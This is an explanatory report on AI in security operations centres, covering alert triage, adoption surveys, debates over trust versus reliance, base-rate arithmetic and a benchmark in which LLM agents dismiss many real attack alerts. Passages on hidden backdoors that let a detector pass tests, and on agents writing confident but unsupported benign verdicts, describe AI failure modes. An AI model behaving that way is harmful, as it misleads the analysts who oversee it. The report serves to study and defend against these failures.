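# Trustworthiness and User Trust in AI Systems for Cybersecurity

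## What does AI do in security work?

Organisations defend their computer systems with software that records activity and people who search the records for signs of attack. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in most stages of this work. Machine-learning models pick out unusual activity, language models answer analysts' questions about it, and some systems investigate on their own and can cut off a user or a computer without waiting for a person. An organisation that installs such a tool has to find out whether it is good enough to depend on. Getting staff to depend on it to the right degree is a separate problem, because they may ignore a good tool or trust a poor one without question.

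This work usually falls to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications and describes the usual division of labour. Tier 1 analysts check alerts first, Tier 2 analysts investigate the ones that look serious, and Tier 3 analysts examine compromised machines in depth and hunt for intruders that alerts have missed.

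### From a login to a closed case

In an invented example, somebody signs in to a payroll clerk's account at 03:10 on a Tuesday, using the correct password, from a country where the clerk has never worked. The login system records the account, time, network address and device, and sends the record to the SOC's central log system, called a SIEM (security information and event management). This login is one event among many. Ndichu and colleagues cite practitioners' reports of large companies whose SIEMs take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day.

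A detector, a model that scores activity, compares the new record with a statistical profile of normal logins to this account or similar ones, built from past records. It gives the record a score, say 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The SOC has set a threshold of 0.80, so the score produces an alert, a notice that somebody has to decide on. Alerts also come from other sources, such as fixed rules that people write by hand, and some cases begin with a phone call. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of the SOC staff asked what triggers a response named alerts from the security software on individual computers, 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named reports from users.

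The alert joins a queue for triage, where an analyst decides which alerts to close, investigate or escalate. A second model may already have filtered or ranked that queue. Ndichu and colleagues describe filters that sort each alert into "pass" or "suppress" before anyone sees it, and models that rank the alerts that pass. No one sees the suppressed alerts, so no one can notice when the filter suppresses one by mistake.

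An analyst who decides to investigate the login checks whether the clerk has reported any travel, whether the device has appeared before, and what the account did next. In the example, five minutes after the login, the account created a rule that forwards all mail from the bank to an outside address. A copilot, a language model that answers an analyst's requests, can speed up this stage. The analyst asks for the account's logins over the past thirty days, and the copilot writes the database query, runs it and summarises the result. The analyst still chooses the questions, so the summary will not include the mail rule if nobody asks about mail rules.

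An agent is a language model that gathers evidence and acts through tools by itself. When an alert arrives, it chooses which records to fetch, fetches more based on what it has read, and gives a verdict with a written justification. What else it can do depends on its permissions. Brett Candon of Dropzone AI, a company that sells such agents, says in ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* that his company's agents only read and investigate, and have no permission to change anything. An agent with wider permissions can also carry out containment, which means limiting an attack by, for example, isolating a computer or disabling an account. In the clerk's case, that means ending the open session and locking the account.

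Finally, someone closes the case and records a verdict and the reasons for it. The verdict can have effects long afterwards, because SOCs use analysts' decisions to adjust filters and detection rules. If an analyst wrongly records the login as harmless, the next similar login may score lower.

Most SOCs use models built by others. Among Crowley's respondents, 38% said they take vendors' products as they come, 31% customise existing tools and 20% build their own. ISC2's *Rethinking AI Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026) lists alert triage, log analysis, report writing and basic threat hunting among the tasks that AI tools increasingly perform or speed up. Junior analysts have traditionally done many of these tasks.

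### Two kinds of error

A false positive is harmless activity flagged as an attack, such as the clerk signing in to check a payslip while visiting family abroad. A false negative is an attack judged harmless. For example, someone might log in with the clerk's stolen password and score only 0.74, too low to raise an alert, or the login might raise an alert that an analyst then closes.

If a person checks each alert before anything else happens, a false positive only wastes that person's time. But if a tool can contain an attack by itself, the same error can interrupt a service, for example by locking a payroll clerk out on the day salaries are due or taking a factory's server off the network because of a routine update. The disruption is immediate, and the people affected complain. A false negative lets the intruder keep their access, and the harm comes later, as stolen data or diverted payments.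 Ndichu and colleagues cite IBM's estimate that the average data breach in 2024 cost $4.88 million. Most missed alerts presumably lead to much smaller losses, but the figure gives an idea of the scale compared with an hour or so of an analyst's work.

Teams also find out about the two errors differently. An analyst who investigates a flagged login discovers the false alarm. Nobody investigates a login that raised no alert, so the SOC doesn't count a miss as an error until damage or an outsider reveals it. A team that judges its tools by complaints will therefore learn of most false positives but few false negatives.

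Moving the threshold to reduce missed attacks increases false alarms, and vice versa. At 0.70, the detector would have caught the stolen password, but it would also have wrongly flagged many more employees on holiday.

### Why teams delegate

The trade-off matters more because analysts don't have time to check everything. A large organisation has hundreds to thousands of detection rules, and according to the practitioners' reports that Ndichu and colleagues cite, these produce a comparable number of alerts per shift. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) puts the average investigation at roughly 75 minutes. At that rate, fully investigating 300 alerts in one eight-hour shift would take 47 analysts. Few organisations could staff that, so analysts have to settle many alerts after a much shorter look or leave them alone. Dropzone AI's survey, as reported by ITPro, found that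 55% of alerts are never investigated or validated and that only 2% of organisations fully investigate every one. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) gives a similar picture. Prophet and Dropzone both sell products meant to reduce the backlog and so have a reason to make it look large, but the staffing calculation makes a large backlog plausible.

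Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by three quantities. The first is the false positive rate, the share of harmless alerts labeled malicious. The second is the uninvestigated rate, the share of all alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. The third is the loss of accuracy during a shift, Q(0) − Q(t), where Q(t) is the analyst's accuracy after t hours of work. A SOC has alert fatigue when at least one of these exceeds what it can tolerate. Because attacks are rare among the recorded events, even an accurate detector can produce a very large number of false alarms.

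Analysts cope with the volume of alerts by suppressing whole classes of them, skimming, and relying on the tool's severity score. They therefore delegate decisions to software well before anyone buys an AI agent. For example, an analyst who opens only the alerts marked "high" is letting the software decide that the others can be ignored.

A copilot eases the analyst shortage but does not end it. Prophet's respondents who use AI reported that it cut investigation time by about a third on average, which would reduce the 47 analysts in the calculation to about 31. Candon told ITPro that chatbot-style tools work only while a person is questioning them, so human capacity still limits the work. In his company's survey, British firms reported the highest use of AI and the lowest share of alerts investigated. Candon has a commercial interest in agents, and a comparison between countries cannot show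 that the type of tool caused the difference, but his reasoning about capacity is sound. If a tool only makes each analyst faster, every case still needs an analyst, so a SOC that wants to clear the queue without hiring will be drawn towards tools that finish cases by themselves.

### How widely SOCs use AI

Adoption figures come from surveys, and many of the companies that run them sell AI to SOCs. Crowley's survey for the SANS Institute, a security training company, addresses the question most directly and is among the more independent. It still involves commercial interests, since the security vendor Horizon3.ai sponsored it and SANS sells courses on AI. The survey had 444 respondents who work in monitoring or security operations. In the June 2026 results, 79% of them use AI or machine-learning tools. For 36% of respondents, the tools are a defined part of the SOC's workflow, while 43%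 use them outside any such workflow, often on an analyst's own initiative and without a consistent way of checking the output. The remaining 21% either work where the tools are prohibited or did not know.

The question probably raises the total in two ways. The answers Crowley charts include none for teams that are free to use AI but don't. "AI or ML" also covers everything from an old anomaly detector inside a purchased product to the newest agent, so the 79% is weak evidence of how many SOCs use language models in their investigations.

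Surveys that ask about more specific uses of AI find lower adoption. ISACA, a professional association that does not sell detection software, reports in *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink* that 37% of organisations use AI to automate threat detection and response, up from 29% in 2025. This appears to be a European figure, because ISACA's *State of Cybersecurity 2025-2026* (2025) also gives 29% for threat detection in Europe. The share varies considerably by region. Among the 147 Indian respondents to the 2026 survey it was 52%, according to The New Indian Express' *Most Indian firms lack AI-specific cyber incident response plans*. ISC2, a non-profit association of security professionals, found in July 2025 that 30% of 436 professionals worked in teams that had integrated AI security tools (ISC2, 2025). Its much larger workforce study that year found 28%,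 with another 41% testing or evaluating them, according to Current Analysis' *ISC2'S Security Study Finds an Overburdened Workforce Embracing AI* (2025).

The vendors' figures for working deployments are surprisingly close to these. Prophet reports 40% deployed and 56% evaluating or piloting, while Dropzone reports 39% in full production. The wording of the question seems to matter more than who asks it. Gurucul, another vendor, surveyed over 700 security leaders with the research firm Cybersecurity Insiders. The figure in the headline of BetaNews' *87 percent of organizations are turning to AI-powered SOC tools* includes those deploying, piloting or evaluating such tools. In the same survey, 31% use them across core detection and response workflows.

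Most SOCs in late 2026 appear to use AI somewhere in their work, and 30% to 40% appear to have made it part of their regular procedure. In a separate SANS survey, the share of IT and security professionals who actively use AI in their cybersecurity strategy rose from 50% to 78% in a year, according to Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*. But in a study of roughly 200 SOCs cited by The Hacker News (2026), only about 10% reported excellent value from AI.

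### Two alerts closed in error

In another version of the payroll clerk example, the company has an excellent detector, which scores the intruder's 03:10 login at 0.95. The analyst on shift has already closed thirty alerts of this type that week, all caused by employees on holiday. The analyst spends twenty seconds on this one and closes it as "travel", and ten days later the company pays its salaries into the intruder's bank account.

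At a second company, a weak agent handles an identical login. It looks up the network address, finds that it belongs to a service that hides users' locations, and attributes the foreign location to the clerk using that service. It writes three tidy paragraphs concluding that the login is benign, but it has not fetched the mailbox records, where the forwarding rule would have revealed the intruder. The analyst finds the explanation plausible and closes the alert, and the intruder steals the salaries here too.

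Crowley considers an analyst who trusts a bad tool the biggest AI risk in a SOC, and the second company is an example. But telling staff to be more sceptical would not have helped the first company, whose analyst dismissed a correct warning.

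## How does trusting a tool differ from its being trustworthy?

The two analysts who closed the payroll clerk's alert made opposite mistakes, but both misjudged how good the tool was. Philosophers and engineering psychologists have both written about this kind of misjudgment, but they disagree partly because they use "trust" to mean different things.

### The case against trusting AI in cybersecurity

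The philosophical argument that bears most directly on security tools comes from Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi (2019), in *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword*. They consider AI that keeps a system working when it receives faulty inputs, AI that responds to attacks, and AI that helps a system withstand attacks by detecting them. They conclude that trust in AI for these tasks is unwarranted, and also that organisations should go on giving AI these tasks. The argument runs as follows:

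1. To trust a tool is to delegate a task to it with no control, or almost none, over how it does the task.
2. Such trust is justified only if the user can assess how trustworthy the tool is, and the assessment comes out well.
3. Nobody can make that assessment properly for AI in cybersecurity.
4. Trust in AI for cybersecurity is therefore unwarranted.
5. Delegation can still be right, as long as the user keeps some control.

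The definition of trust comes from Taddeo's earlier work. *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly* (2017) gives the example of Alice, who tells Bob that the grocery store is closed. Bob trusts her, which saves him from walking to the store to check and from supervising her by asking how she knows. A society without trust in doctors, teachers or drivers would spend much of its time watching them work, but one with too much trust would lose control of what its members do.

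Taddeo and colleagues use "reliance" to mean handing over a task while keeping some control over it, "including, most importantly, its termination". In their sense, a company trusts an agent if it lets the agent close alerts and never looks at the closed cases. If its analysts review some of those cases and can switch the agent off, the company relies on the agent without trusting it.

They treat trustworthiness as a combination of the probability that the tool will behave as expected, given its past behaviour, and the risk the user runs if it doesn't. In a conference talk on the paper, Taddeo (2020) warned against reducing trustworthiness to the probability alone, as if a good reputation were enough. The same detector, with the same chance of failing, is riskier to depend on at an electricity grid than at a bakery. In the paper, they argue that when the probability of the expected behaviour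 is too low, or when nobody can assess it, the risk is too high and trust is unjustified.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody can assess that probability. This is partly because the tools' workings are hard to explain and their behaviour can change as they learn. Testers also cannot try every small alteration to an input that might fool a model, because there are far too many. The more interesting part of the argument concerns the tool's record.

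Suppose a company tests a detector on 10,000 logins and it classifies every one correctly. If later logins resemble the tested ones, the company can be 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. But intruders look for the kind of login that the detector gets wrong, and 10,000 ordinary logins may include none of that kind.

The record is even less informative about tampering. An attacker may have planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misjudge any input containing it. Until someone uses the trigger, the model behaves normally, so it would pass the 10,000 tests just as a clean model would. Because a perfect score is equally likely either way, a team that put the chance of tampering at 1 in 1,000 before the tests should keep the same estimate afterwards.

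None of this makes the detector useless, and the paper says that delegation "can and should still occur". It recommends that standards bodies aim for "reliable AI", meaning a capable tool that somebody continues to control, and proposes achieving this through in-house development, training against simulated attacks and constant monitoring. But reliability ordinarily means how often a tool does its task correctly under the conditions in which people use it, whether or not anyone is watching.

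### Trust as an attitude

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, start from the problem that people rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also mention paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

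Parasuraman and Riley named these failures in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped. False alarms commonly cause disuse, and they often occur because whoever set the alarm's threshold did not consider how rare the dangerous condition is. The analyst who had closed thirty holiday alerts before the real intruder appeared is an example of this kind of disuse.

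Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who work with it. They note that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. A SOC manager might install an agent, cut the junior staff and leave one analyst to approve 400 verdicts in an eight-hour shift, or one every 72 seconds. The analyst might then approve everything or give up on the tool, and either response would have little to do with the analyst's character.

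Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that somebody or something will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. They place it in a sequence from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, where reliance is the behaviour. For example, an analyst learns that a detector caught last month's test attack, comes to regard it as helpful, and intends to follow its next alert. Whether the analyst follows it also depends on workload, self-confidence and the effort involved. An analyst can therefore trust a tool without relying on it, or rely on a distrusted tool because there is no time for anything else.

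Lee and See quote what they call the most widely used definition of trust, by the organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which describes a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that party". On this definition, a person can trust a tool and still watch it closely. Some evidence supports separating trust from monitoring. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See call this result unexpected, and one result in one condition cannot establish that trusting people monitor better, but it does count against assuming that people who trust a tool don't check it.

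Lee and See's view is closer to Taddeo's than it appears from the definitions. Lee and See also write that trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation becomes impractical, which is similar to what happens between Alice and Bob. The two accounts differ over whether the lack of supervision is part of trust or something that trust makes possible.

### Matching trust to the tool

Human-factors researchers treat trust as a matter of degree, so they can ask whether a person trusts a tool the right amount. Lee and See use the term "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the tool's capability. Overtrust, which is trust that exceeds what the tool can do, tends to lead to misuse, while trust that falls short tends to lead to disuse.

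An analyst's trust can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong in particular cases. An analyst who trusts a detector that catches 60% of test attacks about as much as one that catches 95% has what Lee and See call poor resolution. Trust can also be too general. A copilot may write excellent database queries but be unreliable at identifying malicious logins, and an analyst who trusts "the copilot" as a whole will trust it too little for queries or too much for logins. The right level of trust also changes over time. If a company moves its staff to a new remote-access service, a detector may flag innocent logins for weeks, and its alerts deserve less weight until someone updates its baseline of normal activity.

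The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the tool when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. This is hard when the tool is good. If a detector gives the correct verdict in 90 cases out of 100, an analyst who always follows it is right 90 times. A more sceptical analyst who overrules 20 verdicts might catch 6 of the 10 errors but also reject 14 correct verdicts, and so be right only 82 times. Overruling the detector improves accuracy only if more than half of the overruled verdicts are wrong.

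Users need information about a tool to direct their scepticism well. Lee and See distinguish information about its performance (what it has done), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it to do). Trust based on several of these is usually more stable than trust based on one. In these terms, Taddeo and colleagues hold that performance reveals little about future attacks and that opaque models hide much of the process from users. This is also a serious problem for the human-factors account, because people cannot match their trust to a tool's capability if they cannot measure it.

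### Seeming trustworthy and being trustworthy

Users base their trust in a tool on how trustworthy it seems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft report *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) distinguishes this perceived trustworthiness from the system's actual trustworthiness. Wischnewski and colleagues (2023) describe calibrated trust as a match between the two. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues also treat trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour as distinct.

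The distinction matters in a SOC because some features change only how trustworthy a tool seems. The agent that wrongly cleared the clerk's login wrote three tidy paragraphs. Better prose would have made it seem more careful, but it still would not have fetched the mailbox records. A crude interface can make a sound detector seem less reliable than it is.

Trust can also match trustworthiness by luck. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2021) calls trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. An analyst who trusts an excellent detector because the salesperson was charming has the right level of trust, but would have trusted a bad detector from the same salesperson just as much. A colleague who tested the detector against simulated attacks, and would have rejected it had it failed, has warranted trust. A team can check its own trust by asking what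 would have to go wrong with the tool before its analysts trusted it less. If it would take a disaster, their trust depends very little on the tool.

When Taddeo and colleagues concluded in 2019 that trust in security AI is unwarranted, they were judging the grounds for trust, not claiming that every detector is bad. A detector may be free of backdoors and robust to every attack it will ever face, but its owner still has no adequate grounds for leaving it unsupervised, because the available evidence would look the same if it had a backdoor.

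### How much depends on the definition?

The 2019 argument defines trust as giving up control, but that definition alone doesn't make it unwise to trust a security tool. If engineers could prove mathematically that a detector had no backdoor and would catch every attack of a certain kind, it would be reasonable to leave it alone to deal with those attacks, and trust would be justified even in this strict sense. The argument therefore also depends on whether anyone can produce such assurance, which is a question about the technology.

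The step from "trust is unwarranted" to "standards should not aim at trust" depends on the definition of trust. Someone who thinks of trust as Lee and See do can accept all the paper's claims about backdoors and untested inputs, and conclude that users should trust the tool moderately and keep monitoring it. The recommended practice is the same under both views, which differ only on whether to call it trust.

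The definition is also unclear for most real decisions. In one place the paper describes trust as involving no control "or a very minimal level", and in another as involving no control at all. Suppose a SOC reviews 2% of the cases its agent closes and can shut the agent down within a minute. The ability to shut it down suggests reliance, but the 98% of cases that nobody reviews suggest trust. The paper gives no threshold for deciding which it is, so it clearly warns a SOC manager against the extreme case but offers little help with this one.

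A weaker point is the premise that an unassessable probability makes the risk too high. That depends on what the user stands to lose. Let *p* be the probability that the tool fails on a task, *L* the loss if it does, *r* the share of the loss that control would prevent, and *c* the cost of the control. Control is then worth its cost when

*c* < *p* × *r* × *L*.

A team that doesn't know *p* can use the highest value it cannot rule out. If an agent sorts old, closed cases into categories for a monthly report, and a wrong category costs $5 of somebody's time, a $6 check on each case would be a waste even if the agent always failed and the check caught every failure. But if a wrong decision at a power company could cost $10 million and control would prevent half of that loss, control is worth up to $500 per decision even when the failure probability is only 1 in 10,000.

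The paper partly allows for this by accepting that small and medium-sized companies may adopt its requirements only in part, and by reserving full compliance for national security and defence. Its argument therefore seems strong for critical infrastructure and weaker as the stakes fall. It weakens less in a SOC than the low stakes of most alerts would suggest, because analysts rarely know in advance which alert belongs to a damaging attack.

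The paper's premise that systems learn while in use has aged. It still fits a filter that a SOC retrains on its analysts' verdicts, but it applies less well to a language model whose parameters stay fixed between versions. Such a model doesn't drift by learning from its cases, but its vendor may replace it with a new version overnight, and the customer's test results then describe only the old version.

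### Human analysts and ordinary software

Much of the paper's argument about AI seems to apply to people too. Nobody can inspect an analyst's brain, analysts change as they learn, and an analyst with ten years of good service could have been bribed last week. If these facts make trust in AI unwarranted, they appear to make trust in colleagues unwarranted too, which would be awkward for a theory that began with the value of trusting doctors and drivers.

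*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*, a task force report from the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, includes two accounts of how trusting a person differs from trusting an AI system. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, describes trust as a relationship between peers who cannot micromanage one another. She argues that the prospect of losing money, status or liberty gives a human analyst a reason to behave well, but no penalty would motivate an AI system to improve, so responsibility has to stay with the people who build and use it. Taddeo locates the difference in the trustee's opportunity to act against the truster's wishes and in the value the trustee places on having been trusted.

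These replies explain why the word "trust" suits people better than machines. They are less useful for the practical problem, because the threat of prison doesn't help an employer identify an analyst who has already taken the bribe. Employers deal with that uncertainty by limiting what each analyst can access, logging what they do and asking a second person to approve drastic steps. A well-run SOC therefore doesn't trust its analysts in Taddeo's sense either. The argument does extend to people, and security teams had accepted its conclusion about them before they bought any AI.

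One difference between trusting a model and trusting a person is how widely an intruder can exploit a single weakness. Bribing an analyst corrupts one person on one shift, but an intruder who finds an input that fools a detector can use it at any hour and against every other customer with the same model. Many SOCs use vendors' products unchanged, so they may share a weakness without knowing it. This is a reason to control a model more tightly than a person with an equally good record.

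Ordinary software is a closer comparison, since a conventional program can also contain a backdoor that stays hidden for years. Programmers can at least read conventional code line by line, and can sometimes prove things about it, whereas the numbers inside a neural network have no such readable meaning. Taddeo similarly notes in the CEPS report that there are fewer chances to validate an AI system formally. But few companies ever read the code they buy, and Bryson stresses that people choose a network's design, training data and release tests, all of which outsiders can audit. AI therefore differs from other software in degree, and the difference shrinks when the developer keeps good records.

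The argument thus applies to anything that its owner cannot fully inspect and that an adversary has a reason to corrupt, and AI is a severe case. It implies that security teams should keep control of whatever an attacker might turn against them. They already try to do this, so the advice is not absurd and the argument's breadth is no objection to it.

### "Trustworthy AI" in policy

Taddeo and colleagues object to standards that seek to elicit trust "and thus forgo monitoring and control of AI". In a press release on their paper, *New approach needed for defining AI standards in cybersecurity, say Oxford academics* (2019), the Oxford Internet Institute stated that current trust-based standards typically involve little or no control over how AI performs its tasks. In an interview for TNW's *Our goal shouldn’t be to build merely ‘trustworthy’ AI* (2020), Taddeo called "trustworthy AI" a misnomer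 and "trust and forget" a dangerous approach.

This is hard to sustain as a description of the policies. The most influential European text is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), by an expert group of the European Commission. *Keep Trusting*, a philosophical article on the notion of trustworthy AI, recounts that the guidelines inspired the proposal for the EU's AI Act. Human agency and oversight come first among the guidelines' seven requirements. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of the systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that a human overseer can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. Taddeo and colleagues treat this power to interrupt as the most important mark of reliance.

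Policymakers evidently use "trustworthy" for a system with the right safeguards around it, including in the examples that Taddeo and her co-authors cite. The 2019 US executive order called for standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" systems, which treats reliability and trustworthiness as compatible. The international standard on neural networks concerns ways of assessing robustness, and an assessment is a form of scrutiny. Taddeo and her co-authors also praise the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for requiring continuous monitoring, yet the OECD presents those principles as a guide to trustworthy AI. The contradiction appears only when one reads Taddeo's definition of trust into these documents.

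Her concern makes better sense as a prediction about what people will do with the label. A purchasing manager who sees a certificate of trustworthiness may decide that the SOC no longer needs to review the agent's closed cases, whatever the standard says about oversight. In *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly*, Taddeo describes how people stop noticing a technology until it goes badly wrong. Her example is COMPAS, software that US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it had wrongly rated 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white ones. Certificates could well encourage this kind of inattention, but the definition of trust can't establish that they do. Somebody would have to test it on purchasing managers and analysts.

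A better defence of Taddeo's strict definition starts from the reason for delegating. If analysts repeated every investigation an agent completed, the agent would save them nothing. Even spending five minutes on each of 300 closed alerts would take 25 hours, or just over three analysts for an eight-hour shift. To save time, a SOC has to leave some of the work unchecked, and Taddeo's definition focuses on that work, where nobody would catch an error. An analyst can be wary of the agent and still leave those cases unchecked, so measuring attitudes would miss the risk.

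Taddeo's later work leaves more room for degrees of trust. In *On the Risks of Trusting Artificial Intelligence* (2021), she examines how far trust in AI for cybersecurity tasks is justified, and which measures allow an organisation to rely on AI where trust is not justified but it is still beneficial. A human-factors researcher would ask a similar question about the same SOC. Both would want to know how much of the agent's work people check, whether they check the right part, and how quickly they can stop the agent.

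### Four combinations

For most purposes, it is clearer to use "trust" for a user's willingness to depend on a tool and "reliance" for acting on its output. Trustworthiness is a property of the tool and includes reliability, resistance to attack and limits that the user can find out. Reliability alone is not enough, because a detector with a dormant backdoor performs well until the attacker uses the trigger.

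The table combines the tool's reliability with the user's reliance. This is a simplification, because a user in either "appropriate" cell will still make some mistakes, such as accepting a reliable tool's wrong answer or rejecting an unreliable tool's correct one.

| | The user relies on the tool | The user does not rely on the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **The tool is reliable** | *Appropriate reliance.* A well-tested mail filter quarantines an invoice that carries malware, and the analyst leaves it there. | *Under-reliance.* A good detector warns that a server is sending files abroad at night. The analyst assumes it is a backup and closes the alert, and the theft continues. |
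| **The tool is unreliable** | *Over-reliance.* A copilot that often omits records reports no other activity on a stolen account. The analyst closes the case while the intruder is still logged in elsewhere. | *Appropriate non-reliance.* A model keeps labelling the company's own maintenance scripts as malware and misses real malware. The analysts disregard its labels and examine the files themselves. |

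## How reliable are the tools when nobody is attacking them?

Using the table requires knowing how reliable the tool is, but a SOC usually has to rely on a percentage from a research paper or a vendor's announcement. Even a correct percentage can be a poor guide to how the tool performs in daily use, mostly because attacks are rare.

### Rare attacks and false alerts

Suppose a company records one million events a day, and 10 of them belong to attacks. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. An average day then brings:

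- 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alerts
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

Only about 1% of the alerts are attacks, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of all events correctly. People who judge a test by its accuracy and overlook how rare the condition is commit the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to security with Bayes' theorem. If *b* is the share of events that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless events that it flags, the probability that an alert is an attack is

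*b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

Axelsson imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving ten records. Even a detector that caught every malicious record could flag no more than 1 in 100,000 harmless ones for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of malicious records at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. The false alarm rate therefore affects the quality of the alert queue much more than the detection rate does. In the earlier example, raising detection from 99% to 100% would add one true alert every ten days, while cutting the false alarm rate tenfold would remove 900 false alerts every day.

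Real queues can be worse than the example. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC, where only about 1 in 10,000 daily alerts (0.01%) was linked to a true attack.

The same arithmetic makes the absence of an alert look more informative than it is. An event that triggers no alert is almost certainly harmless, but so is an event picked at random. A detector that never raised an alert would be right about 999,990 of the million events, and its accuracy of 99.999% would be higher than the working detector's. Overall accuracy is therefore useless here. A buyer needs to know the tool's recall, the share of attacks it catches, and its precision, the share of its alerts that are attacks.

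Per-event detection rates understate how many attacks a SOC can catch, because an intruder usually leaves several traces and the SOC needs to notice only one. If an attack leaves ten events and a detector has an independent 50% chance of catching each, it misses all ten only about once in 1,000 attacks. The true miss rate is higher because events from the same attack often resemble each other, so a detector that misses one is more likely to miss the rest. It is still lower than the 50% miss rate for single events.

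### Why laboratory scores are too high

The calculation assumed that the 99% and the 0.1% were right, but published rates often come from tests that are easier than the real job. In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why researchers had published so much on machine-learning intrusion detection while so few working networks used it. *SoK* (2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning in security, recounts that in 2022 Arp and colleagues looked for ten common faults in 30 papers on machine learning for security and found at least three in each. The list in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) includes inaccurate labels, data snooping (letting information from the test data leak into the training), ignoring the base rate and testing only in the laboratory.

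A common form of leakage comes from splitting the data at random. Suppose a research team trains a detector on a random 70% of a year's logins and tests it on the rest. If a criminal group tried 500 stolen passwords in June, about 350 of those logins end up in the training data and 150 in the test data. The detector recognises the 150 because it was trained on others from the same attack. A SOC doesn't have this advantage when a new campaign begins, because nobody has labelled any examples of it yet. Ndichu and colleagues recommend splitting by date, for example training on the earliest 70% of the records and testing on the latest 30%, and reporting how performance declines over time.

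The tools become less reliable because of drift, the gradual change in what normal activity and attacks look like. Staff change their hours, the company replaces its software, and intruders adopt new methods. Splitting the data randomly into training and test sets hides drift, because both sets then cover the same months.

Many test sets also contain far too many attacks. If half the test events are malicious, the example detector has a precision of 99.9%. Its precision on the million daily events was only 1%, and that is the figure that describes the analyst's queue.

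Poor labels are harder to notice because, in most organisations, the "true" answer is whatever an analyst recorded when closing the alert. If 10 attacks occurred and analysts recognised 6, a detector that finds those 6 appears to have perfect recall, though its real recall is 60%. A better detector that also finds the other 4 appears to have raised 4 false alarms.

Newer work repeats some of these problems and adds others. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), by Evertz and colleagues, checked 72 papers on security research with language models for nine pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. The papers' authors discussed only about 16% of the pitfalls that were probably or certainly present, and none discussed the failure to identify exactly which model they had tested. The nine pitfalls differ from the ten used in 2022, so comparing the two counts can't show whether the field has improved,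 and a pitfall doesn't necessarily change a paper's result. But a reader in 2026 still can't assume that a published score has passed basic checks. Field evidence also remains thin, as only a small subset of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues graded had evidence from working SOCs.

### Agents that close alerts on too little evidence

An agent chooses what to read, so it can fail in a way that a detector cannot. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested this with a benchmark called ALERT-BENCH. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM, which raised alerts on both the attack and ordinary traffic. The agent starts with one alert and no other evidence. It can search for related alerts, follow an address or user name through the records, count alerts and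 look for unusual patterns. It then has to escalate or dismiss the alert.

The team tested five ways of organising the investigation on the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of which belonged to the attack. All five used GPT-4.1, a language model from April 2025. Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and then gives a verdict. ReAct chooses each search based on the last result. Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict. Self-Refine criticises and revises its own verdict. Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) writes questions to check its verdict and answers them before revising it.

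Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, did best, but it still dismissed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). CoVe dismissed 70.2% while using more than six times as much text per alert. Direct-Prompt's F1 score was 0.744 and CoVe's was 0.371. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. Self-Consistency sent analysts just 8.5% of all alerts, but it dismissed 54.2% of the attacks, so a manager who looked only at the reduced workload would overrate it.

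In the investigation transcripts, ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result means only that one query matched nothing, but the agents often treated it as a reason to close the case. On harmless alerts, empty results changed the dismissal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points, so a SOC that watched its agent handle only those alerts would not have noticed the problem.

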